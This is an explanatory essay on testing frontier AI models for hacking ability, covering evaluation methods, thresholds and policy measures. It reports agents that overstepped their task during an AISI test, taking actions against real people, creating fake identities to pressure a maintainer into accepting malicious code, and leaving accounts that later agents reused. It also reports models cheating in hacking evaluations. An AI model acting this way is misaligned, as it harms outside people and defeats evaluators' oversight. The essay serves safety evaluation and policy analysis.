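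Evaluators can run far fewer trials by not repeating tests whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces optstop, a tool that keeps testing where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) illustrates this with a planned test of 200 questions and ten attempts at each. It reports that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine trial settings and reached equivalent conclusions. The tool samples more cautiously when a model scores close to zero, because a rare success matters most there. However, it only reduces repeated trials of a setup that evaluators have already chosen, so it doesn't help them decide which scaffold to try.

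A developer can also start with cheap tests and run expensive ones only when a model comes close to the threshold. METR's protocol does this by setting cautious thresholds. When a model crosses one, the usual response is to pause and build better tests before taking costly precautions. In 2024, METR thought that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The leading models passed that point long ago, so developers can no longer use this quick check to rule out substantial risk from them.

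False alarms are a serious objection, because protections are expensive and can keep useful models from honest users. Evaluators who use the most generous assumption at every step will flag nearly everything. The successes also have to be genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If 4 of the invented model's 32 successes were cheats, and all 4 came at the larger budget, its true score at 10 million tokens would be 28%. The gain per step would fall to 8 points and the projection to 44%, which is below the threshold, so a few bad runs can reverse the verdict.

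Developers can reasonably respond to an alarm by building a better test, but METR points out that they will be under great pressure to design it so that the model passes. METR wants independent experts, and the public where possible, to scrutinise any change. A developer could also agree on the second test in advance. In the invented case, it could commit to running all 100 tasks at 1 billion tokens whenever the projection exceeds 40%, and to accepting the result.

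### The danger of realistic tests

A model can do more damage in a test that imitates a real attack more closely. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what its security staff found after they noticed unusual data leaving an AISI system on 28 July 2026. AISI had been comparing two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

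Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the person who had to approve the change, but that person refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse.

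AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. Faulty test design was part of the cause. Some prompts wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents behaved this way even with the right instructions, so fixing the prompts wouldn't have been enough.

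AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each run, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and they check that the model can solve the task by the intended route.

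These controls could bring back some of the elicitation gap. An agent that can't search the web may fail a task that a real attacker's agent would complete. If a monitor stops a run because the agent has started deceiving a stranger, counting the run as a failure would also be misleading, since an attacker would have let it continue. Evaluators can report stopped runs separately. If monitors stopped 5 of the invented model's 68 unsuccessful runs, its score would be between 32% and 37%. To estimate what internet access adds, evaluators could compare results with and without it on harmless tasks.

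Evaluators can still build demanding tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes its hardest practice network so far. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route for attackers to find. Both Astra models, with their safeguards against hacking disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An evaluator who stopped building harder tests after a model first completed The Last Ones in April could have missed that difference.

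### Measures beyond testing the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that better tests will not be enough, and propose putting duties on other people too. A company that sells a coding agent far more capable than the model inside it is best placed to test the agent and add protections, whereas there is little point in regulating a language-learning app as if it were a frontier model. In the invented case, the seller of the scaffold that adds 10 points would have to check how it affects hacking ability. Such sellers are hard to find among a huge number of builders, and it would be almost impossible to enforce any duty on a hobbyist who posts the same scaffold online and then abandons it.

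Rules can also apply to a whole company instead of one model. For example, a company could require a safety review before it lets customers use far more reasoning per task, even if the model hasn't changed. That would catch the step from 10 million to 1 billion tokens in the invented case. But company-wide rules are of little use for open models, and licences could protect large companies from new competitors. Goemans and colleagues also warn that such rules can turn into paperwork.

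For agents, they suggest limiting what each one may access, using identifiers to link its actions to somebody responsible, and testing how several agents behave together. These measures would help with gains that appear only when agents cooperate, which tests of a single copy would miss. AISI's incident included a small example, in which one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

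Cloud companies could look for misuse that requires a lot of inference compute by checking who their customers are, scanning some activity for dangerous content, or watching for unusual patterns of computing. Each of these methods raises legal and privacy problems, and false alarms would be common. Suppose 10 customers out of a million are planning an attack, and a monitor flags 90% of them and 1% of everybody else. It flags 9 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. If the company acts only when a second, independent monitor of the same quality also flags the customer, it still catches about 8 attackers but flags only about 100 innocent customers. Goemans and colleagues also think these signals are most promising in combination. But an attempt with a billion tokens may cost only a few hundred dollars, so it might not look unusual.

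Societal resilience means making an attack less harmful when other measures fail. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person with a dangerous design can't easily obtain the material. Such defences work whichever route the attacker used to improve the model, even if no evaluator tested that route. But each kind of attack needs its own defence, and many defences take years to build.

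Critics can reasonably call much of this premature. Nobody has shown that cloud monitoring would work at the necessary scale, or even that it would be legal. Many separate new duties could also take money and skilled people away from testing models, which is still the most direct way to find a dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may prove impossible, but argue that waiting until model testing has clearly failed would leave governments with nothing ready. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if others took on some of the responsibility, although they say developers should keep assessing their own models.

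Their reply justifies studying all of these measures now, but not imposing all of them. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that would be worth having anyway. Careful review of code from strangers protects software against human attackers as well as AI agents, and it stopped the worst attempt in AISI's incident. Cloud monitoring has no such advantage, and a small trial would be a better start than a legal duty.

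AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the same lag applied to the hypothetical model, strong safeguards would keep most attackers from getting its abilities for about half a year, which may not give defenders long to prepare.
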